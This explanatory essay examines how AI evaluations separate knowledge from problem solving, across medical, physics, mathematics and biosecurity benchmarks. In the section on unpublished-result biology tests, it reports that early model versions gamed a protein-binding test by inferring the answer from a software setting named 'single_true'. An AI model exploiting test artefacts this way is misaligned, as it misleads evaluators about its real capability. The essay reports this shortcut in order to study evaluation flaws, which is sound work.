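Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues gave models script concordance tests, in which the candidate rates how much a new fact should change a doctor's opinion. They used 750 questions from ten sets, nine of which had never been public, according to *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early version of the study. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified.

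The final version appeared in 2025 and covers ten models. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The models optimised for reasoning matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, a review from October 2026, reports that the models chose the ends of the scale too often and the neutral middle too rarely. They treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*.

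Some of the lost marks may reflect how models use the scale. If 12 members of the expert panel rate a fact 0 and six rate it +1, an answer of +2 earns nothing, even though it is in the same direction as the six. But giving weight to an irrelevant fact is a real error of problem representation, because understanding a case includes recognizing which facts are irrelevant.

A study from April 2026 found a related weakness in newer models. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases (HealthDay, 2026; Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The models usually named the right final diagnosis but were worse at listing the possible diagnoses. This weakness appeared when information was lacking, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*.

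Another study, published in *Science*, found that an OpenAI model consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real cases from an emergency department, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. In 143 published cases from a medical journal, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time. The model's training data may have included some of the published cases, but that is less likely to explain its results on the emergency cases.

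*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) identifies the model as o1-preview. In McCoy's study, o1-preview scored 58%, below GPT-4o. The same model therefore did better than doctors at diagnosis but worse than experienced doctors at judging how much a new fact should count, so neither result measures clinical reasoning as a whole.

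### Problems with no published answer

Physicists and mathematicians have set models problems to which there was no published answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. Without AI, a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical one. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues reported how many problems five agents had solved, with and without access to the web:

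| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

One problem shows the difference between recalling a method and adapting it. It resembles a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions but asks for the answer in four. Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its formulas unchanged, which gave the wrong answer, while Astra adapted the formulas.

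Astra had also memorised a great deal. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature. Removing web search had little effect, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of that literature. Physicists also need both the formulas and the ability to use them.

At first Astra seemed to have made several more errors. When the experts checked, they found mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right.

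The only problem that Astra failed when it had web search was an inverse problem, in which the agent had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution required reading the question's terms rather loosely, and none of the five solved it. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers do have to work out what caused imprecise data. Evidence about human experts is also scarcest for novel cases like this.

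Each agent had only one run, and a few solutions may have leaked because some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems. The problems also called for known techniques rather than great originality. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence of originality. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 8 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", which says that a random network on a grid has no infinite connected cluster at exactly the density above which such clusters appear. Both results have formal versions in which a computer can check every step. For some other open problems, the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics, so they are unlikely to have supplied the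 key ideas.

No model could have memorised these proofs, because they didn't exist yet. Choosing and combining techniques to prove something new is problem solving by any ordinary standard, even if the models learned those techniques from their training text, since mathematicians also work with techniques they have learned.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may arise because testers solve different amounts of the problem in advance. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first have to build a theory, choose a question to study with it and turn that question into a calculation. Their test begins after these steps. In their experience, agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard. KWBench tests an earlier step, in which the model has to recognize what the question should be. A similar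 test with the car that won't start would tell the model only that the car is dead, instead of asking whether voltage reaches the starter motor.

It also matters whether anyone can check the answer. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100. The probability of at least one correct proof in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a computer that can check proofs will find it. Without a way to check, the user has to pick an attempt at random and will be right 1% of the time. A computer can't check a plan for dealing with a difficult employee this way, and a bad plan can look sensible for months.

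Newer models are also better overall, which makes it hard to judge how much the other two explanations contribute. Most of the failures on altered medical questions come from models released in 2024 and 2025, while the successes in physics and mathematics come from models released in autumn 2026. No model was tested on both KWBench and TheoPhysEval. Still, progress in reasoning hasn't always helped with recognition. On KWBench, a version of GPT-5.4 labelled "xHigh", apparently the same model at a higher reasoning setting, passed 12.8% of tasks, while the ordinary version passed 21.1%.

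An evaluator could separate these explanations by running GPT-6 Astra on KWBench with and without a hint that names the kind of problem. A high score without the hint would suggest that the earlier failures were limited to older models. If Astra did well only with the hint, the obstacle would be recognizing the kind of problem. A low score both times would mean that Astra can't solve these problems even when told what kind they are, or that the criteria are unreasonable.

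Models' proofs of new theorems are enough to show that they do more than memorise. But a model that can prove a new theorem may still misread a situation at work, and its ability can vary a lot even within one profession. On *PhysicianBench* (May 2026), which tests agents in patient-record systems, GPT-5.5 scored 46.3% overall, with almost 60% in endocrinology but 29% in kidney and urinary medicine. On KWBench, at least one of the two best models passed 82 tasks, but both passed only 26 of them.

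Evaluators have to measure problem solving separately in each field where a model might cause harm. Results are often quick to check in computer security, as in mathematics, but slow to arrive in a biology laboratory, so a model's success in computer security is weak evidence about its ability in biology, and vice versa.

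## How can a test score be split into knowledge and problem solving?

A model that scores 80% on a science test may remember most of the field but reason poorly, or it may reason well despite gaps in its memory. Researchers have four main ways to tell these cases apart, all of which depend on assumptions that can fail. They can ask the model for a fact and then ask it to use that fact, give it the facts, estimate the two abilities statistically, or rate in advance what each question requires.

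### Asking for the fact, then for its use

A matched pair is a recall question about a fact and a problem that requires that fact. For the car that clicks but won't start, the recall question could be whether a flat battery makes the headlights dim when the starter draws current. The problem would be the driver's description, which includes the bright headlights among other details. A model that gets the question right and the problem wrong has the fact but didn't apply it.

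Suppose two models each take 100 such pairs. Model A recalls 95 of the facts and solves 40 of the problems, while model B recalls 80 and solves 64. On an ordinary test with four recall questions for each problem, A scores (4 × 95 + 40) / 5 = 84% and B scores (4 × 80 + 64) / 5 = 77%, so A ranks first. The pairs tell a different story. If neither model ever solves a problem without the fact, the results must break down like this:

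| Out of 100 pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the fact and solves the problem | 40 | 64 |
| Recalls the fact but fails the problem | 55 | 16 |
| Does neither | 5 | 20 |

A solves 40 of the 95 problems for which it has the fact (42%), and B solves 64 of 80 (80%). A user who could look up the missing facts would probably get much more help from B.

The assumption that no problem is solved without the fact may be false, because a model might guess or find another route. In the worst case for B, it solved all 20 problems whose facts it couldn't recall and only 44 of the other 80, or 55%. B still leads, because A's 42% is already the highest figure its totals allow, but with closer totals the assumption could decide the ranking. An evaluator should therefore check the results pair by pair.

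Real results include every combination of knowing or not knowing the facts and answering correctly or incorrectly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses 2,925 comparison questions about scientists and asks separately for the two facts behind each comparison. Most of the correct comparisons came from cases where the model knew both facts, but models also got some of those cases wrong. A correct answer without the fact is harder to interpret. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) pairs factual questions with decisions about the same situation, and the model answers each question separately so that the factual question can't serve as a hint. The paper warns that a right decision alongside a wrong fact doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut, because the wrong fact may not have mattered.

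Testers also have to decide when a model "knows" a fact, since it may answer differently each time. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) samples ten answers and counts the fact as known if no wrong answer comes up more often than the right one. This rule is lenient, because a model that gave the right answer three times and seven different wrong answers would pass.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) pairs problems with statements that test the knowledge needed to solve them. In one example, a woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes a high dose of the drug metformin. The model has to classify whether these facts support, contradict or leave open the claim that the treatment will help her and protect her kidneys. It also has to label two statements as true or false. One correctly states that the dose is dangerous for someone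 with such weak kidneys, and the other wrongly states that it is acceptable. Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 92% on the knowledge statements and 25% on the problems. They averaged 4% on problems that required combining drug, dose, schedule and diagnosis. The models mostly gave the same answer when a question was repeated, so random slips don't explain the errors.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Random guessing gets half of the true-or-false statements right but only a third of the three-way problems. The statements also direct the model to the kidneys, which it has to notice unprompted in the problem. Some of the answer key is questionable too. One group of problems gives patients' results on a drug, without a comparison group, followed by the claim that the drug worked. The answer given in the key is that the report contradicts the claim. But Jullien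 and colleagues define a contradiction as a case where both can't be true, and the drug may well have worked. "Leaves it open" looks like the better answer, but a model that chose it was marked wrong. The test also had only ten examples of each of its four kinds of problem.

### Supplying the facts

In an open-book test, the evaluator gives the model the facts and counts how many problems it still fails. If the score rises a lot, missing knowledge was a large part of the difficulty.

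*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) shows such a rise on a test of almost pure recall. It asked 34 models for lists of facts, such as the college teams that went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. Without extended reasoning, the best model scored below 37%. Every model improved greatly when given the Wikipedia page with the answers.

Scientific problems are a harder case because the solver also has to apply the facts. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, work through each question. They extracted the general facts from its reasoning, leaving out anything that referred to the question or gave away the answer. They then gave these facts, followed by the question, to two much smaller models, Qwen and Llama. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen's score rose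 from 35% to 47% and Llama's from 28% to 44%. As a check, they also gave the small models facts extracted from their own reasoning, which made no real difference.

They then trained versions of both models on worked solutions in mathematics and science. Given DeepSeek-R1's facts, these versions scored about 55%. For Qwen, having the facts therefore added roughly 12 points, and reasoning better with the same facts added roughly another 7. Neither helped with the remaining 46% of the questions, although some of the supplied facts may have been incomplete or irrelevant.

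This split is flawed because choosing the facts is part of solving the problem. A physics novice may know the law of conservation of energy and the formula for a spring without seeing that a problem calls for both. Giving him exactly those two facts supplies most of an expert's representation of the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that supplied facts may narrow the search even when the model could already recall them, and one of their experiments suggests that they do. They trained a version of each model on mathematics alone. This version recalled scientific facts about as well as the original (73% against 72% for Qwen on facts related to GPQA), but facts taken from its reasoning helped the original more than facts taken from the original's own reasoning. The original could already recall most of the facts from the math-trained version but had not produced them when they were needed.

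A tester can make the supplied facts less of a hint by mixing in true facts from other questions in the same subject, as Li and colleagues did in one check. The model then has to pick out the relevant facts, as a person with a textbook does.

A right answer in an open-book test may also come from memory or a lucky guess. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) therefore compares answers to the same questions under four conditions: with no source, with the full text, with passages found by a search, and with only the relevant evidence. If a model failed with the full text but succeeded with only the relevant evidence, that would suggest it can use the evidence but couldn't find it.

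Testers can also remove the need for facts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) had models write and repair proofs in abstract logic, in a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A computer checked every step. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87% and 92% on a common set of mathematics problems, but on one of the proof-writing tasks they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively. Models also wrote proofs containing faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps in isolation.

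A test of abstract logic measures reasoning with very little help from memory, but it may be a poor measure of problem solving in a particular field. Much of a mechanic's skill, for example, lies in knowing which facts about cars are relevant to a problem, and an abstract logic test doesn't measure that.

### Estimating ability from the pattern of answers

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

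P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and e is about 2.718. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it has a 73% chance of answering correctly when a = 1 and a 95% chance when a = 3. If its ability is one unit below, the chances are 27% and 5%.

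A computer estimates these numbers by looking for the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. This can place models on the same scale even if they answered different questions. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), discrimination varied about tenfold between questions in each of eight benchmarks, so some questions carried far more information than others, even though a plain percentage counts them all equally.

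The formula has only one ability term, though, so it can't separate knowledge from reasoning. The tester first has to sort the questions into knowledge and reasoning groups, then estimate an ability from each, θ_K and θ_R. To predict success on a real task, the tester must also decide how the two abilities combine.

In a compensatory model they add up, so that plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other:

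P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_K + θ_R)))

A model with θ_K = 3 and θ_R = −1 then has an 88% chance of success, the same as a model with 1 and 1. But suppose the task has a knowledge part and a reasoning part, and the model must succeed at both. The first model has a 95% chance on the knowledge part and a 27% chance on the reasoning part, which multiply to 26%. The balanced model has a 73% chance on each, which gives 53%, about twice the first model's chance.

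The second assumption becomes much stricter as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of completing all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If half of the steps need only recall, perfect recall would raise that chance to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and further knowledge could not raise it any higher. An agent that noticed and repaired half of its errors on every step would also reach 60%, with no new knowledge. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each unrepaired error ruins the task, which underestimates success in many kinds of work. Adding the abilities together overestimates success wherever one missing piece makes the whole task fail.

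### Knowledge and reasoning in scientific agents

The most ambitious attempt to separate knowledge from problem solving in realistic work is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers ran AI agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In some domains, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In others, it had to work out something hidden, such as the layout of an electrical circuit, the structure of a molecule from its spectra or the ions in a solution.

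For each domain, experts also wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions, one testing knowledge and the other reasoning. One knowledge question asks for the combined resistance of several equal resistors in parallel, while a reasoning question asks for the resistance between two points in a small network of resistors. Ríos-García and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula separately to each set, which gave them two abilities for each of three models in each domain. They then predicted how often the agents succeeded at the actual tasks from these abilities, the domain, the scope of the task and the software that connected the model to its tools.

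Ríos-García and colleagues report that reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, meaning the differences in success that their statistical model captured. Domain and scope accounted for 30.1%, and the connecting software for only 1.5%. But they are inconsistent about the first figure. In the abstract, they attribute the same 41.4% to the underlying AI model as a whole, and in the appendix they give 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together, with a range from 41.4% to 48.8%. The result is therefore good evidence that the choice of AI model matters far more than the connecting software, but poor evidence that reasoning matters more than knowledge.

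The raw scores make the difficulty plainer. These are three of the eight domains, with the average score on the narrowest version of the tasks when agents used a standard interface for calling tools:

| Domain and measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular simulation: knowledge | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Molecular simulation: reasoning | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Molecular simulation: tasks | 80% | 13% | 60% |
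| Molecule from spectra: knowledge | 81% | 46% | 67% |
| Molecule from spectra: reasoning | 31% | 14% | 31% |
| Molecule from spectra: tasks | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Ions in a solution: knowledge | 70% | 25% | 60% |
| Ions in a solution: reasoning | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Ions in a solution: tasks | 56% | 6% | 16% |

In molecular simulation, the models score almost the same on the questions, yet one did six times as well as another on the tasks. The tasks evidently required something the questions didn't test, perhaps persistence, skill with the tools or noticing errors.

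To see how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the agents' written records, called traces, with categories such as hypothesis, test or evidence. On 25 traces, its labels matched those of human experts about 96% of the time. In 68% of traces, the agent didn't use some of the evidence it obtained. Only 26% of traces showed the agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it. One agent simulated the spectrum of the molecule it had proposed, saw that it didn't match the measured one and wrote that the proposal was wrong. It then blamed the simulation and submitted the same molecule.

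That agent knew how to read a spectrum, so it didn't fail for lack of knowledge. The 68% is harder to interpret, because agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural domains (82% of traces), where they generally did best, and less often in the domains that required testing hypotheses (60%). Many results in routine work may need no response.

In another experiment, similar to an open-book test, researchers started agents partway through an earlier successful run, with the first steps already done. One or two good steps were enough to improve on the usual result when agents had to build a machine-learning model. But agents that had to identify a molecule or the ions in a solution improved only if they started one or two steps from the end, which suggests that they lacked more than a good start.

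These results come from old models, GPT-4o from August 2024 and the other two from August and September 2025. Nobody has published the same breakdown for the strongest agents of October 2026, which solved nearly all of the unpublished physics problems that experts set them. GPT-OSS-120B also made formatting errors in 41% of its traces. The researchers did not correct these errors, so some of its failures had nothing to do with science.

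### Rating what each question demands

The fourth method starts by rating the questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven describe general abilities such as logical reasoning, five describe areas of knowledge, and two describe other things that make a question hard. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved without her knowledge may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

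The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. For each scale, they plotted how a model's share of right answers changed as the demand increased, and read the model's ability off the curve. Together, these abilities form the model's profile. In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low, and the surplus on the third doesn't make up for it. This again uses the strict assumption that every demand must be met. For their most accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a separate program that learned from the data how the demands combine.

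One of the two extra scales, volume, covers difficulty that comes from the number of steps. Ten easy additions make a hard question if all ten must be right, though the mathematics is no harder than in one. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would get all ten right about 60% of the time, and a tester who looked only at that score might conclude that the model was bad at adding. The other extra scale, atypicality, rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one.

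*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several of the same researchers, tied these scales to the share of the world's population that could meet each demand. Compared with people, current models ranked higher on knowledge than on the other scales. If that is right, a test made up mostly of factual questions will make models look more like human experts than they are. But the comparison depends on a language model's estimates, because nobody has tested a sample of the whole world's population.

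### Can the two abilities be separated at all?

Models that know more also tend to reason better, and Ríos-García and colleagues found this correlation in their own estimates. If the two abilities always rose and fell together, any way of splitting a score between them would fit the data equally well. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise cautions that its findings do not imply a strict separation between knowledge and reasoning.

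Knowledge and reasoning can be correlated and still be distinct, just as taller people tend to be heavier but a person can gain weight without growing taller. A change that affects one much more than the other would show that they are distinct. Zhou and colleagues found that models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while training models to reason at length raised their logical and quantitative reasoning. In Li and colleagues' study, mathematical training improved performance on scientific problems but barely changed recall of scientific facts. The two can also be measured separately within a single answer. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores each step once for whether its facts are correct and once for how much closer it brings the model to the answer, and a step can do well on one score and badly on the other.

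It is harder to make sure that a "reasoning" question needs reasoning. In item response theory, high difficulty means only that few test-takers get the question right, so an obscure fact and a subtle inference can have the same difficulty value, b. Human labels are not always reliable either. One of Ríos-García and colleagues' reasoning questions asks which settings affect the accuracy of a certain kind of simulation, which a specialist could answer from memory. Another question, about microscope modes, is described as "Reasoning-based" but also tagged as requiring knowledge.

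To select questions that test reasoning, Li and colleagues kept those that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little time to think and right with more. They assumed that the model had the same knowledge both times. This left 1,260 of 15,567 questions. People who checked a sample attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning. The filter is sensible but imperfect, because Li and colleagues' other results suggest that thinking for longer also helps a model recall facts.

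The shortage of models is a serious problem for item response theory. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) confirms in simulations that the uncertainty about a question shrinks with the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving it takes four times as many. Tests for people often have thousands of test-takers, but Ríos-García and colleagues had three models. They had to estimate 858 unknown numbers from 1,251 right or wrong answers: a difficulty and a discrimination for each of the 417 knowledge questions, plus the 24 abilities.

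In such cases, the results depend heavily on assumptions about what values are plausible. The results can also be strange. Ríos-García and colleagues write that two of the three models effectively lack the knowledge needed to plan the synthesis of molecules, although every model answered at least 69% of the questions testing that knowledge correctly.

Testers can reduce this problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* splits the models into two halves and fits the formula to each, to check whether the estimates for the questions match. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, keeps each question's difficulty fixed as new models are added, which puts models from different periods on one scale. Demand scales avoid the problem because a model's profile doesn't depend on how other models did, though it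 does depend on the ratings being right.

Matched pairs don't require other models either. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for model A's 42% and 9 for model B's 80%, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. An evaluator with one new model and a few weeks before its release may learn more from 100 well-made pairs than from an elaborate statistical model.

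## What do current tests of dangerous capability measure?

Most of AI developers' biology tests report a single score, so a reader has to judge from the questions whether it reflects recall or problem solving. That judgement can matter a lot. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. To find out whether Astra could help a novice overcome this obstacle, OpenAI used four sets of written questions, along with red-team exercises, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four question sets.

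### Textbook facts and published protocols

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, is close to a pure test of recall. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique from the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) write that many of these questions resemble a science quiz. They suggest this is because WMDP's makers wanted to help developers remove hazardous information from models. A quiz suits that purpose because asking for a fact is the simplest way to check whether a model has lost it.

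By June 2025, models had largely saturated WMDP, meaning the best ones scored too high for the test to distinguish between them. OpenAI didn't use it to assess Astra.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to laboratory work. Its multiple-choice questions ask models to interpret figures, work with DNA sequences and correct errors in protocols, the written instructions for experiments. In ProtocolQA, one part of the benchmark, the question writers put an error into a published protocol and described the result of following the altered version. The model has to say how to fix the protocol. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make, and they point out that anyone planning harm could look up the correct protocol. A model that remembers the published version could also find the error by comparing the two texts, without understanding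 why the experiment failed.

Ho and Berg also considered LAB-Bench largely saturated, but its multiple-choice options seem to have made it much easier. OpenAI turned 108 of LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%. Astra scored 41% in September 2026, over a year after Ho and Berg's article. Astra may have lost some marks for sensible answers that weren't in the answer key, but the scientists faced the same difficulty.

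### Troubleshooting in writing

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions about laboratory methods that have legitimate uses but could also be misused. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets a mark only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets practical knowledge that people shouldn't be able to find on the internet.

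OpenAI built one of its question sets with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It contains 60 unpublished questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with four options each. For another set, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They wrote three questions about each protocol. In each question, a realistic mistake leads to a failed result, and the model has to explain what went wrong. Twelve other scientists took this test for comparison.

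Astra refused some of the questions because they looked dangerous. OpenAI reports one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as right. The middle column below shows the score with refusals left out, which can be calculated from the other two.

| Test | Expert comparison | Astra, refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 56% | 60% | 63% |
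| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% (80th percentile) | 41% | 43% | 45% |
| Gryphon Scientific set | 80% (most common expert answers) | 63% | 86% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% (80th percentile) | 48% | 57% | 63% |

Whether Astra beats the experts on the Gryphon set depends on how refusals are counted. The scores imply that it answered 38 questions correctly, got six wrong and refused 16. To match the experts' 80%, it would have needed to answer ten of those 16 correctly. It seems likely that it could have, given how well it did on the questions it answered, but the questions a model refuses may also be the hardest. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound on what Astra can do.

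### Facts that only practitioners know

OpenAI describes the Gryphon questions by who can answer them. The tacit-knowledge questions should be obscure to anyone outside the field, and only people who have tried a protocol should know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. But the question writer has put the answer into words, so it is no longer tacit in the strict sense. It is a rare fact, which a scientist who has tried the protocol may simply remember.

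Such a question can still be a good test for people, because someone who knows the answer has probably done the work. A language model's correct answer doesn't support that inference, either here or on medical examinations.

Rarity can still make a question a better test of reasoning for a model than for a person. Suppose one type of car often clicks and won't start after heavy rain because water gets into a particular connector. A mechanic who has repaired three of these cars remembers the connector. Someone who has never heard of the fault could work it out from a description of the weather and a few voltage readings. If the fault appears nowhere in a model's training text, the model has to work it out or guess.

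It is hard to be sure that a fact has never been published. OpenAI calls the Gryphon set uncontaminated because nobody has published the questions, but the facts needed to answer them may still be in a doctoral thesis, a manual or an online forum. The altered protocols in TroubleshootingBench are a stronger precaution, because a model can't find the mistake just by remembering the original protocol.

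Astra's results suggest that it relies on more than memory. It scored 48% on the unpublished protocols and 41% on the published ones, and it outscored the 80th-percentile expert only on the unpublished ones. A model that mostly remembered protocols should have done better on the published ones. This is weak evidence, though, because the two tests have different questions and groups of experts.

### What a 22% expert score means

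Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, although they could use the internet and answered questions in their own areas. This sounds as if specialists don't know their field, but much of it comes from the scoring. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then

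p⁶

This equals 22.1% when p is about 78%. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get the whole question right less than 2% of the time. The scoring also widens the differences between test-takers. OpenAI reports that SecureBio measured Astra at 57.8% on this test, leaving out refusals, which corresponds to a p of about 91%. On these assumptions, the model makes fewer than half as many errors per statement as the experts do, which is impressive, but less dramatic than the difference between 58% and 22%.

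The questions may also explain part of the low score. Success on one medical case only weakly predicts success on the next, and the same could be true of laboratory methods. A virologist who is excellent with one technique may rarely have used another in the same specialty. Experience also differs between laboratories, so what always fails in one may work in another. An expert who disagrees with the answer key may therefore be right. The physicists who wrote problems for TheoPhysEval found several mistakes in their own solutions only after Astra's answers differed from theirs.

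The Gryphon set raises the same doubt. Its 80% baseline is apparently the score of the most common expert answer to each question, so that answer contradicted the key on 12 of the 60 questions. Most experts may share a misconception on those 12, or the key may be wrong. Such a baseline is also much harder to beat than an average. If half the experts choose the right option and the others spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the most common answer is right even though the average expert scores 50%. We therefore can't tell from the 80% and the 22.1% which group of experts was better.

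Finally, these figures are based on few experts. OpenAI's warning level for the virology test depends on roughly the eight best of 36 people, and its level for TroubleshootingBench depends on the best two or three of 12. Several more good troubleshooters in either group could have noticeably raised that group's warning level.

A model that beats these baselines has shown that it can judge failed experiments in writing better than most of the specialists who took the test, which is more than a quiz could show. But here too, the question writer has already picked out the relevant observations, and test-takers cannot repeat a step to see what changes.

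### Rare expertise and unpublished results

SecureBio's World-Class Biology has 96 questions that the model answers in its own words. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must contain and errors it must avoid. Biologists with a PhD averaged less than 14%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. SecureBio measured 53% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 68% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol and 62% for Astra. All three scores exclude refusals.

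People disagree about what this test measures. SecureBio says it assesses knowledge that only a handful of world-class experts have. The Beam report calls it a test of advanced problem solving, in which models interpret experimental findings and combine ideas from different parts of biology. Both may be right, because a question can require both a rare fact and an inference from it. But the score doesn't show whether a model that failed lacked the fact or couldn't make the inference. A biologist who scored 10% might do far better with a list of the relevant facts.

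A test can rule out recall by asking for the results of experiments that nobody has published. OpenAI does this in some of its tests for the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a new kind of biological threat. In one test, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and has to predict the rest. Astra scored 0.40, below the warning level of 0.60 that OpenAI had set (a perfect prediction would score 1). It also stayed below the warning level on the other two tests that use unpublished results.

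These tests have their own problems. Setting the warning levels was difficult, and OpenAI based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. A model might also do well by finding statistical patterns in the measurements it receives, without much understanding of the protein. Some early versions of the model found a shortcut in an older test, which OpenAI is now retiring. The model had to say which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI didn't tell it that only one would. Those versions inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true".

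### Tasks that agents carry out

Agents can do some biological work directly because it takes place on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a set of such tasks. In the most practical one, an agent has to write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Software simulates the robot and checks the program against fixed criteria. Nine biologists who could also program had up to five hours for the task and averaged 0.20 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got a perfect score in all ten runs.

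The agent has to produce something that works, so this is better evidence of operational skill than an answer about a protocol. But Liu and colleagues note that the laboratory method and the robot's programming commands are well documented in public. The biologists needed at least a year of laboratory experience and two years of Python programming, but no experience with this robot. Someone who programs it every week would presumably have scored much higher than 0.20.

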